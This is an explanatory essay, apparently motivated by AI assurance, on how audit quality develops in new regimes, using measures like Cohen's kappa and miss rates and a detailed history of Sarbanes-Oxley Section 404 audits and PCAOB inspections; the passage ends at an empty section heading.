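# How the quality of auditing develops in the first years of a new audit regime, and what this implies for AI assurance

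## What an audit regime is and how its quality can be measured

An audit is an outsider's examination of an organisation, made so that other people can rely on the result. The best-known audits are of company accounts, but governments and industries have since extended the practice to factory emissions, card payments, information security, personal data and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In the first year of each extension, auditors have little experience of the subject and nobody has tried the standard at scale. How good audits are in these early years, and how long auditors take to become competent, affects how much anyone should trust the first audits of AI systems and their developers.

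An audit gives its reader assurance, which is an independent party's reasoned conclusion, based on evidence, that an organisation or system meets stated criteria. An audit regime is the arrangement that produces this assurance, and it consists of a standard, the organisations that must meet it, the auditors, and whoever approves and checks the auditors.

### Who does what

In an invented example, a country requires every warehouse that stores vaccines to pass a yearly audit. Under the standard, storage rooms must stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius, an alarm must sound when they do not, and the warehouse must keep a temperature log. One warehouse, Harbour Cold Store, is the auditee. It chooses an audit firm and pays the fee, as auditees usually do. The firm is the auditor, a term that here includes what some regimes call assessors, certifiers or scanning vendors. Its staff spend two days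 reading the log, setting off the alarm and questioning the night shift, and then report whether Harbour meets the standard. The reader who relies on the report is a hospital that buys vaccines from Harbour and cannot inspect the warehouse itself. An oversight body, in this case a public agency, licenses the audit firms, re-examines a sample of their files each year and can withdraw a licence.

Suppose the alarm is broken on the day of the visit, but for the past week a guard has read the thermometer every half hour through the night and written down the temperature. The guard might serve as a compensating control, a safeguard that an auditor accepts in place of one that is missing or has failed. The auditor has to judge the risk of accepting it, because a guard can fall asleep and the standard doesn't mention guards.

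The international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts involves the same parties. Under this standard, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), every engagement has at least three parties: a responsible party (Harbour), a practitioner (the auditor) and intended users (the hospital). At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, according to *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales. A check that Harbour orders purely for its own managers would therefore not count.

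The IAASB also distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came up to suggest a material error. The criteria in the standard used for the audit must also let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, which rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A regime can therefore fail before any audit begins if competent people interpret its standard differently.

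Audits are often confused with certification and regulatory inspection. An audit ends in a reasoned conclusion about whether the auditee meets the standard. Certification adds a certificate, which a certification body issues based on an audit and which the auditee can show to customers. In a regulatory inspection, public officials use legal powers to examine the organisation themselves, and can usually order changes or impose penalties. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* (2020), the British edition of the international vocabulary, lists inspection, certification and accreditation as separate functions. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certification body is competent to certify others.

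The most obvious weak point in the design is that the auditee pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment on environmental audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Under this arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the permitted level when the true emissions were typically higher. The auditors may have been able to measure emissions accurately, so poor audits are not always a sign of inexperience, and time alone would not have improved these.

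AI auditing often lacks several parts of this arrangement. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, found that more than half of the documents name no explicit auditor role and that most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor. The reviewers counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities, but over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the count reflects published research more than auditing practice.

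### Three ways an audit can go wrong

Even with honest people in every role, an audit can fail through inconsistency, checklist drift or lack of expertise.

Inconsistency means that different auditors reach different conclusions on the same or equivalent evidence. For example, one auditor accepts Harbour's guard and another does not. Some inconsistency is tolerable, because competent people will sometimes disagree when a standard leaves room for judgement. But the amount can be large, even in a long-established system. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with restaurant inspectors in Seattle and King County, Washington. Pairs of inspectors visited the same premises together and scored violations separately, and they disagreed 60% of the time. Ho explains that they differed over how large a risk was and how the health code applied to the particular circumstances.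 They were public inspectors, not hired by the restaurants, which rules out the Gujarat explanation.

Checklist drift occurs when auditors come to complete standard forms and tests instead of judging risk. Harbour's auditor ticks "thermometer present and working" on a form. Every entry on the form is true, but the thermometer hangs beside the cooling fan, in the coldest spot in the room, and the vaccines near the door are too warm. Auditees can adapt to the form too. Michael Power, an accounting professor at LSE, argued in *The Audit Society* that organisations were introducing quantitative performance measures to make themselves auditable. The IAASB warns of a related danger, that tests may become too predictable to work if the auditor discusses detailed procedures with the auditee beforehand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) name decline into a "checkbox exercise" among their main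 worries in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers.

A checklist is not in itself evidence of drift. The surgeon Atul Gawande made a popular case for checklists as simple reminders in complex work, and critics answered that they lead people to apply rules mechanically and overlook real dangers. A natural experiment does not clearly support either side. A 2018 Cato Institute research brief by Ho, Sherman and Wyman describes how the same Seattle health department revised its code in 2005 and put roughly half of the violations on a checklist, while inspectors went on recalling the rest from memory. The researchers compared 15 violations whose content had not changed, across 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors. The checklist had no appreciable effect on what inspectors cited, but making a violation more prominent had a pronounced effect. This suggests that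 a form's format matters less than whether it directs attention to the largest risks, though the study covered restaurants and a fairly concrete code.

Lack of expertise is harder to see from outside, partly because auditing takes two kinds of knowledge. The IAASB distinguishes assurance skills, such as planning, gathering evidence and weighing it, from expertise in the subject. An accountant may know nothing about refrigeration, and a refrigeration engineer may never have had to decide how much evidence is enough. In a new field, few people have both kinds of knowledge. An audit firm can bring in an outside expert, but it keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion, so someone on the team must be able to judge whether the expert's work is adequate. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest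 that organisations form consortia when none has all of this knowledge alone.

The problems can also hide one another. An auditor who does not understand cold storage will probably rely on the form, and two auditors who rely on the same form will agree, so inconsistency falls even though the audits are no better.

### Agreement between auditors

No definition of audit quality has gained universal recognition (IAASB, 2021). One of the two most cited is the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, traces this definition to the economist Linda DeAngelo in 1981. It separates competence (discovering the breach) from independence (reporting it). Nobody can observe that probability directly, so researchers and oversight bodies use substitutes, four of which matter most for young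 regimes.

The simplest is agreement. An oversight body orders duplicate audits, in which a second auditor independently examines the same auditee, and counts how often the two conclusions match. Suppose two auditors each judge the same 100 firms:

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Auditor A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

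They agree on 90 firms out of 100, which sounds good. But both auditors pass nearly everyone, and two people who pass nearly everyone will agree most of the time without looking at anything. If each passed 90% of firms at random, both would pass a given firm with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Chance alone would yield agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the auditors actually achieved:

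kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. The figure here is low because both auditors failed only 5 of the 15 firms that at least one of them failed. A firm that auditor A fails has an even chance of passing with auditor B.

Kappa also depends on how common failure is. If the auditors had both passed 45 firms, both failed 45 and split on the other 10, raw agreement would again be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is higher when auditors use both categories about equally often, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters*. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) calculated several rival indices for the same 85-5-5-5 table and got values from 0.68 to 0.88. They recommend one that Bangdiwala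 devised. In another of their examples, two raters agree on 90 passes, split on 10 units and never fail the same unit, so raw agreement is still 90% but kappa is slightly below zero. Comparing the kappas of two regimes with different pass rates is therefore risky, and a published study should give the whole table.

None of these indices measures accuracy. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement between two raters is usually called reliability, and agreement between a rater and a known right answer is called validity. Suppose that, in the example of 100 firms, all 15 firms that either auditor failed deserved it, and 20 of the 85 that both passed have a serious defect which neither auditor knew to look for. Then 35 firms are defective, and each auditor has caught 10 and missed 25, or 71%. Kappa is 0.44 with or without the hidden defects. Auditors who trained on the same course or use the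 same form are likely to share such a blind spot. Shared incentives can also lead auditors to agree on wrong results. The Gujarat auditors, who wrote down figures just under the limit, might have agreed with each other very well.

### Defects that come to light later

The miss rate is the share of serious defects present at the time of an audit that the audit did not report. This is close to what the hospital wants to know about Harbour's auditor. The share of audit opinions that are correct is a different measure, and it can make a very poor auditor look good. If 2 warehouses in 100 have a serious defect, an auditor who passes all 100 without inspecting them is right about 98 and has a miss rate of 100%.

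In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) define audit quality as the accuracy and reliability with which audits identify material misstatements, and they consider a similar idle auditor as an objection. They answer that the idle auditor troubles people because it makes them fear future errors, so procedure matters only as a means to accuracy. They also argue that accuracy can be measured, at least over a whole population of audits, because companies publicly correct accounts that prove wrong. This is a fair answer for company accounts, but a new regime may have no equivalent of the public correction, which would leave the numerator of the miss rate largely unknown.

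The denominator is hard to measure even for accounts, because some defects never surface. In a survey of executives at large US companies by Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg, cited by Doxey and colleagues, none admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly. An indirect method that mixed the fraud question with innocuous statements gave an estimate of 12.4% over five years, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2% to 23.6%. A miss rate that counts only known defects is therefore likely to be too low, by an unknown amount.

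Evidence of whether an auditor's judgement was right may also take years to arrive, a delay called the feedback lag, and the auditee changes in the meantime. If Harbour's vaccines spoil in November, the fault may have appeared after the audit in March. Hindsight can also distort how people assess the auditor's judgement. The IAASB says they should assess it on the facts known to the auditor up to the date of the report.

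### What inspectors of auditors find

Oversight bodies mostly measure the deficiency rate, which is the share of inspected audits in which they found that the auditor had too little evidence for the conclusion. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, in a statement that Doxey and colleagues quote, says that regulators judge an audit by whether the auditor did the work needed to be in a position to detect a misstatement, not by whether the accounts were misstated. An inspector can check this before anything goes wrong, and an auditor who did no work fails even if the accounts are correct.

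The deficiency rate is easy to misread. Oversight bodies rarely inspect every audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, generally looks at only a subset of a firm's engagements, according to the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia. Doxey and colleagues report that most of its inspections target high-risk audits, so the rate does not describe the average audit. The rate also changes when inspectors become stricter or more lenient, even if auditors work as they did before. And because a file's thoroughness does not show whether the auditor's conclusion is correct, auditors who learn what inspectors like to see in a file will lower the rate even if they find no more defects.

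### Planting the defects

A seeded-fault test provides the known list of defects that is otherwise missing. The tester builds or borrows a system, plants defects in it and sends in the auditors. At Harbour, the agency might swap in a thermometer that reads three degrees low and delete one night from the log. Within days, anyone can count the defects each auditor found and compare auditors on identical evidence. Researchers have run such a test on the vendors that scan online shops for payment card security.

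The result depends on which faults the testers choose to plant. They can plant only defects they have thought of, so the test will omit any fault that the whole field overlooks. A mock system is usually simpler than a real one, and auditors who know they are being tested may take more care than they would in a normal audit. The tester also needs to include some sound systems, because otherwise an auditor who fails every system would get a perfect score.

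### Four older regimes

Four regimes have run long enough for researchers and oversight bodies to have gathered evidence of at least one of these kinds.

| Regime | What the auditor judges | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control audits under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Whether a listed company's safeguards against errors in its accounts work | Law passed 2002, first audits 2004 |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) | Whether a business protects card data as the card companies require | December 2004 |
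| ISO 27001, an international standard | Whether an organisation manages information security systematically | October 2005 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of the EU | Whether an organisation handles personal data as the law or an approved scheme requires | Applied from May 2018 |

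## Sarbanes-Oxley internal control audits in their first years, 2004 to 2009

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, two large companies that had disguised their results. Section 404 concerns internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. An example is a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also record it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to report on that assessment, under a standard written by the PCAOB.

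A 1977 law already required US public companies to maintain internal controls, and auditors had reported on the controls of large banks since 1993, according to the background section of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* (AS2). But most companies and audit teams had never done anything like the new audits, and they had little time to prepare. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved AS2 on 17 June 2004, and the first audits covered financial years ending on or after 15 November. They applied only to companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares (Whalen and Manyak, 2020, *SOX 404 Disclosures*). Smaller companies began publishing managers' assessments of their controls three years later, and Congress eventually exempted them from the internal control audit.

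### What an auditor did under AS2

AS2, as published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), defines three grades of flaw in a company's controls. A control deficiency means that employees cannot prevent or detect misstatements in good time in the normal course of their work. A significant deficiency leaves more than a remote likelihood of a misstatement that is "more than inconsequential". A material weakness leaves more than a remote likelihood of a material misstatement, roughly one large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A company with a material weakness may still have correct accounts, because the definition does not require a misstatement to have occurred. A single material weakness means that the company's controls are not effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion.

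At a manufacturer that buys parts from hundreds of suppliers, for example, the auditor would look at controls that affect the whole company, such as the work of the audit committee, and identify the accounts that could contain a material error, including purchases. The auditor would then perform a walkthrough, which means following a single purchase from the original order to the published accounts. This involves using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them. AS2 suggests asking what kinds of errors they have found. If a clerk has never found one, either the earlier controls are very good or the clerk doesn't know how to spot an error.

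Next, the auditor chooses the controls that matter most for purchases and considers whether each would catch the likely errors if staff followed it. The auditor must also check that staff do follow it, and asking them is not enough. A manager may sign a payment voucher without reviewing it, so the auditor may need to repeat the manager's check of the prices and sums. Manual controls that staff perform many times a day need many tests, while one test may be enough for an automated control. Finally, the auditor grades any deficiencies, allowing for compensating controls. For instance, a monthly reconciliation might catch an unauthorised payment that a faulty approval procedure let through.

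### The first-year audits

In 2005, PCAOB inspectors reviewed parts of a limited selection of these audits. In its *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005), the board concluded that the audits were often less effective and less efficient than intended under AS2. Companies and audit firms were short of staff trained and experienced in designing, evaluating and testing controls. Many companies were documenting their controls for the first time and repairing systems they had neglected for years. They finished late, so auditors often had to plan their work before the company had a stable set of controls to audit.

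AS2 encouraged auditors to examine the controls and the accounts in one integrated audit. In most of the engagements the inspectors reviewed, teams ran two separate audits in parallel. This wasted effort. It also meant that when teams found an error in the accounts that revealed a control deficiency, a significant number did not reconsider which controls were risky.

Most teams also worked from the bottom up, starting with detailed tests of individual controls rather than company-wide controls. Even teams that spent a lot of time on company-wide controls mostly left their detailed tests unchanged afterwards. In most engagements, auditors put about the same effort into each area whatever its risk. Some low-risk areas got more work than they needed, and in some cases a high-risk area got too little.

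The findings on compensating controls bear most directly on whether the opinions were right, because accepting such a control could turn an adverse opinion into a clean one. In several cases, auditors found deficiencies early but did not judge their severity until after the year had ended, when managers and auditors often looked for controls to offset them. Some auditors then took managers' word that a compensating control worked without testing it. Others accepted senior managers' general oversight of the accounts as compensation for a specific failure at a much lower level. At Harbour Cold Store, this would be like relying on the night guard without looking at his temperature notes, or on the manager's general interest in the cold rooms.

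Inexperience and haste explain much of this, and many auditors admitted before the inspections began that they had not applied parts of AS2 well. But some of the problems came from the firms' manuals. Most firms told their staff to sort controls into three categories when deciding how far to rely on tests by the audited company's internal auditors and other employees. These categories resembled ones that the PCAOB had included in its draft standard of October 2003 but removed from the final version. New auditors depend heavily on their firm's manual, so a mistake in it can affect every audit the firm performs.

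The PCAOB used words such as "some", "many" and "most" to describe how common these problems were, so nobody can calculate a deficiency rate from its report. Its inspectors also focused on areas they considered risky, and most of the audits they examined had finished before the board issued its main guidance in May 2005.

### A formula for grading deficiencies

Grading deficiencies was perhaps the hardest judgement that AS2 required, and firms tried to standardise it. On 28 October 2004, less than three weeks before the first year-ends, nine accounting firms, including the four largest, published *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004). The PCAOB did not endorse it, according to IAS Plus' *Framework for evaluating internal control deficiencies* (2004), but many audit teams used it.

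The framework consists of two flowcharts with notes. With the first flowchart, the auditor decides whether a failed test reveals a deficiency or only a negligible exception. The second leads to a grade, partly by arithmetic. Suppose that a clerk at the manufacturer must match every supplier's invoice to a delivery note. Purchases of $40 million a year pass through this check, and the auditor regards an error of $5 million as material. In a sample of 25 invoices, the clerk skipped the check once, a failure rate of 4%. With such a small sample the true rate could be considerably higher, and the usual statistical calculation gives an upper limit of 14.7% at 90% confidence. The framework's term for the $40 million is gross exposure, and it defines a second quantity:

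adjusted exposure = gross exposure × upper limit deviation rate = $40 million × 0.147 = $5.9 million

The adjusted exposure exceeds materiality of $5 million, so the auditor should treat the deficiency as a material weakness unless a tested compensating control or a further look at the likelihood of an error justifies a lower grade. If only $30 million had passed through the check, the adjusted exposure would be $4.4 million. That is below materiality but well above 20% of it ($1 million), the level at which auditors using the framework presume that an error is more than inconsequential, so they would normally classify the deficiency as a significant deficiency. Finally, the auditor asks whether a prudent official would judge the matter more severely.

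The arithmetic is less exact than it looks. The 14.7% is an upper limit on how often the clerk fails, and the share of wrong invoices is probably much lower, because an invoice can be right even if nobody checks it. But the $40 million of recorded purchases does not limit the value of the bills that the company forgot to record. The framework made allowance for such problems. It listed qualitative factors to consider, was written for "knowledgeable and experienced individuals", and warned that mechanical use would not necessarily lead to an appropriate conclusion.

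In its 2005 review, the PCAOB credited the framework with making audit teams more consistent within and between firms. It also thought the framework's apparent statistical precision may have pushed auditors towards "simplistic quantitative thresholds" and away from the qualitative evaluation that some cases needed.

Both effects arise because a formula directs every team to the same few quantities. Without a common method, two inexperienced teams might grade the clerk's lapse differently, and an investor could not tell whether the companies or the auditors differed. A formula reduces that difference, but teams using it tend to give less weight to whatever is hard to count, such as why the clerk skipped the check. The clerk may have been distracted, or a manager may have told the clerk to let a false invoice through. The second case is far more serious, but the sample shows one failure in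 25 either way.

Any team that relied on the number alone had fallen into checklist drift. How much harm this did is uncertain. The PCAOB gave no figures for the gain in consistency or the number of wrong grades, and it accepted that decisions made with the framework could comply with AS2. One effect it suspected was simply that auditors spent more time than necessary on grading.

### The second year and the change to AS5

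In 2006, PCAOB inspectors reviewed parts of about 275 second-year audits. The PCAOB found in its *Report on the Second-Year Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2007) that most firms had made progress in combining the internal control audit with the financial statement audit, for example by giving both to the same team. More auditors started with company-wide controls and then tested fewer detailed ones, and several firms saved effort by testing less where the risk was lower. The PCAOB attributed many of the improvements to easier deadlines, more experience, and changes in the firms' methods and training.

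So auditors learned something within a year. But the inspectors mainly checked efficiency, and an auditor who reaches an opinion with less work has not necessarily become better at finding weaknesses.

Auditors also kept relying on numbers in the second year. In many engagements, they chose which accounts to test purely by size, frequently because the firm's tools automatically included every account above a threshold. Buildings and equipment might exceed the threshold but pose little risk, while a smaller account based on complex estimates could be risky. Most firms also set percentage ranges for how much testing auditors had to do themselves, although PCAOB staff had said in May 2005 that this was mainly a qualitative question. Auditors frequently chose the most cautious end of the range. Personal experience probably does little to correct this reliance on numbers when the firm's own tools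 require it, and some firms had no system for checking whether their teams were following the 2005 guidance.

In June 2007 the PCAOB replaced AS2 with *Auditing Standard No. 5* (AS5). It had concluded that the audits brought significant benefits, including better financial reporting, but cost more than expected and sometimes involved unnecessary work. Under AS5, auditors are to start with company-wide controls and concentrate on the greatest risks, with more emphasis on controls against fraud. The board also removed some mandatory steps. AS2 had required a walkthrough for every major class of transactions, and the board believed that some auditors had performed these mechanically to satisfy the rule. AS5 specifies what the auditor needs to understand and allows other ways of learning it. While drafting AS5, the board deleted more required steps because they could contribute to a "checklist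 approach".

The definition of a material weakness also changed, from "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement to a "reasonable possibility" of one. The PCAOB had said in 2005 that the two phrases meant the same thing. But the old wording may have led companies and auditors to use a much lower threshold of likelihood than the board intended, according to the explanation of the draft that Compliance Week published. If so, a cautious auditor might have reported a material weakness in 2004 but classified the same flaw as less severe in 2008.

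According to Whalen and Manyak, PCAOB inspectors examined how auditors were applying AS5 in 2008 and 2009. The board's 2009 report on some 250 audits comes from this period. Inspectors did not focus on whether auditors had gathered enough evidence for their opinions until 2010. Other research gives a better idea of how often the opinions were wrong before then.

### How many weaknesses went unreported

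Counting reported weaknesses can't reveal the miss rate, because a company with an unreported weakness looks the same as one with good controls. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) instead examines companies that later restated their accounts to correct errors, and whose errors could be linked to control weaknesses that existed at the time. It checks the Section 404 reports that accompanied the original accounts to see whether they had disclosed those weaknesses.

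Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness, according to Rice and Weber's summary of their paper. The rest, about two thirds, had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time, though one would expect it to rise if auditors were getting better at finding and reporting weaknesses.

Auditors may have overlooked these weaknesses, or they may have noticed them and not insisted on disclosure. The factors that Rice and Weber identified suggest that both happened:

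| Less likely to report an existing weakness | More likely to report an existing weakness |
|---|---|
| Companies that needed outside capital | Companies in poor financial health |
| Larger companies | Companies with earlier control problems or restatements |
| Companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit services | Companies that had recently changed managers or auditor |
| Clients of the largest audit firms | Companies whose auditors put in more effort |

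The link with effort fits the idea that auditors who did more work found more. The links with capital and fees look more like effects of incentives, which more training would not remove. A company about to raise money has a reason to keep quiet, and an auditor that earns large consulting fees has a reason not to argue.

The 32.4% figure applies only to companies that restated, and Rice and Weber say it is unclear how far their results extend to weaknesses that never led to a restatement. An auditor who discovers a weakness may look harder at the accounts and correct the errors before publication. The company then has no need to restate, so the sample omits a weakness that the auditor found. The sample also omits weaknesses that neither the auditor nor anyone else has discovered. These omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The finding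 about the largest audit firms is especially doubtful because auditors influence which companies restate.

Some companies discovered the mistake sooner and amended their first Section 404 reports. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* (Chan, Lee and Seow, 2008) compared 56 companies that disclosed material weaknesses only in these amendments with 344 that had disclosed weaknesses for 2004 straight away. Late disclosure was again more likely among larger companies, clients of the four largest audit firms and companies that paid a larger share of their fees for non-audit work. It was less likely where the audit committee met more often or the company had more weaknesses, perhaps because several are harder to overlook than one. The study cannot show how many companies never corrected their reports, but its results overlap with Rice and Weber's, which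 makes it less likely that theirs came from an unusual sample.

### Who paid for disclosure

An auditor can learn from a wrong opinion if it has consequences. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) examined what happened to 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses in their controls before restating and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted after restating that their controls had been weak.

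The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse:

| Outcome | How much more likely after an earlier disclosure |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the SEC | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Change of top management | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

The researchers allowed for the size and duration of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it, which makes a case against them easier to win. The companies that disclosed weaknesses may also have had worse problems that the researchers could not measure, so disclosure may not account for the whole difference.

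Even so, the study found no evidence that companies faced worse consequences for failing to report a weakness than for reporting one. Auditors were also somewhat more likely to lose or leave a client that had disclosed a weakness, which could teach them not to report weaknesses.

### Better controls or less careful auditors

Meanwhile, adverse opinions became much rarer. Auditors gave 454 for 2004, according to figures from the research company Audit Analytics reported by Cooley PubCo (2018). That was 15.9% of all opinions, although the year included only companies whose financial years ended after mid-November. For 2005, the first full year, 492 of 3,905 opinions were adverse, or 12.6%, and the share then fell every year to 3.5% for 2010, according to Whalen and Manyak. An earlier count in Audit Analytics' *SOX 404*, as of June 2010, shows a steeper drop, from 16.9% in the first year of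 the regime to 2.4% in the sixth.

If auditors rarely report a weakness that isn't there, the share of adverse opinions is approximately:

share of companies with a material weakness × (1 − miss rate)

A fall from 15.9% to 3.5% is a drop of 78%. It could mean that material weaknesses became 78% rarer while auditors missed the same share of them, that weaknesses stayed equally common while auditors reported 78% fewer, or some mixture of the two. For example, if the share of weaknesses that auditors reported halved, weaknesses would still have had to become 56% rarer to produce the observed drop.

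Many companies began with neglected control systems, and by 2007 they had found and corrected thousands of deficiencies, according to a board member's remarks in the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*. Restatement figures also suggest improvement. The Journal of Accountancy reported that between 2005 and 2006 restatements fell by 14% among companies subject to Section 404 and rose by 40% among those not yet subject to it. Total restatements peaked at 1,784 in 2006 and fell to a ten-year low in 2009, according to a later article in the same journal. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that, among companies that claimed to have effective controls, restatement rates were 46% higher where no auditor had reported on those controls.

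The companies without an auditor's report were also smaller, which weakens these comparisons. Results from companies having their first internal control audit are more persuasive. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), at least 10% of these companies received an adverse opinion in every year since 2004 except 2009 and 2012. If auditors had become more lenient with everyone, first-time companies should have received fewer adverse opinions too. It seems more likely that many companies improved after their first audit, although auditors may also have become more lenient with clients they knew well.

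The main evidence that auditing became less careful is Rice and Weber's finding that auditors reported a shrinking share of existing weaknesses. Better controls would make weaknesses rarer, but would not obviously make auditors report a smaller share of those that remained. Rice and Weber therefore suggest that the fall in adverse opinions may not reflect better controls, a concern the SEC had also raised. A more innocent explanation is that companies fixed the obvious weaknesses first and left auditors with the ones harder to find. The new definition of a material weakness may also have lowered the count after 2007 without any change in companies' controls or auditors' care.

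Better controls and missed weaknesses probably both contributed, though the available figures can't separate their effects. Better controls alone probably don't explain the very low share at the end of the decade, because the share rose again after inspectors began asking for more evidence in 2010, and reached 6.7% for 2016.

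## What inspection of auditors changed in Sarbanes-Oxley audits, 2010 to 2026

The PCAOB began inspecting control audits more strictly in 2010, and adverse opinions then rose. If the stricter inspection caused the rise, auditors learned something from it that they had not learned in six years of practice. We can't tell from the inspectors' own figures whether this happened, because those figures also depend on how strict the inspectors are.

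### How an inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits by Deloitte, mostly of accounts for 2024. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors picked 48 of these for their risk and 12 at random. A special team picked the other four to study particular topics, such as audit work that the firm had sent to offshore service centres.

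Inspectors read only part of each audit file, mainly the complex or risky areas and those where auditors have often gone wrong before. At Deloitte, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits they inspected and at inventory in 22. They work from the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can therefore judge whether the auditor had enough evidence, but often can't tell whether the auditor's opinion was wrong.

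The firm receives a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to object. The board can then change any finding. Once the report is final, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026).

Part I.A of the published report lists the audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. Three of the 64 Deloitte audits were on this list, a deficiency rate of 5%. In one, the audit of a consumer goods company, the auditors had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business units.

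Part II of an inspection report contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB must keep these confidential unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB published further parts of two earlier inspection reports because quality control problems remained unresolved after 12 months. The rule gives firms a reason to act quickly, but investors never learn about the faults that firms fix in time.

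### Why the deficiency rate rose

The first results of the stricter approach covered eight large firms. In 46 (15%) of the 309 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2010, the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion on controls, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*. In 39 of the 46, the auditor also had too little evidence for the opinion on the accounts. The two problems are linked because auditors who trust a company's controls test its accounts less.

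Many of the failures concerned management reviews. Suppose a finance director looks over each division's monthly figures and investigates anything odd. An auditor who relies on this review needs to know how large a discrepancy must be for the director to investigate it. If the threshold is $10 million, the review is unlikely to catch a $5 million error. Auditors often did not check the threshold. Some also accepted such reviews as compensating controls without testing them properly. This had been one of the most serious mistakes in the first audits in 2004, and auditors were still making it a decade later.

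Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, gave figures for the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) in a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*:

| Inspection year | Control audits inspected | With control-audit deficiencies | Rate | All inspected audits with any published deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 236 | 38 | 16% | 79 of 250 |
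| 2011 | 213 | 48 | 23% | 80 of 225 |
| 2012 | 197 | 64 | 32% | 76 of 208 |
| 2013 | 211 | 76 | 36% | 85 of 219 |

The rate more than doubled in three years, but this need not mean that audits got worse. If inspectors rarely criticise an adequate audit, then:

reported rate = share of audits that are inadequate × share of those that inspectors catch

Suppose 40% of control audits were inadequate throughout, and inspectors caught 40% of them in 2010 and 90% in 2013:

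2010: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

2013: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

These assumptions reproduce the published rates exactly with no change in the audits, but other assumptions fit the rates too. If inspectors had caught 90% of inadequate audits in both years, the share of audits that were inadequate would have risen from 18% to 40%. If audits had improved and the inadequate share had fallen from 50% to 38%, the reported rate would still have risen from 16% to 36%, provided that inspectors caught 32% of inadequate audits in the first year and 95% in the second.

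The last column of Franzel's table suggests that inspectors turned their attention to controls. The number of audits with any published deficiency rose slightly, from 79 to 85, but the number with deficiencies only outside the control audit fell from 41 to 9. Earlier figures also suggest this. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, counted no control-audit deficiencies at the Big Four for 2008. These firms are unlikely to have gone from faultless control audits to failing more than a third of them in five years.

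### What auditors did after a critical report

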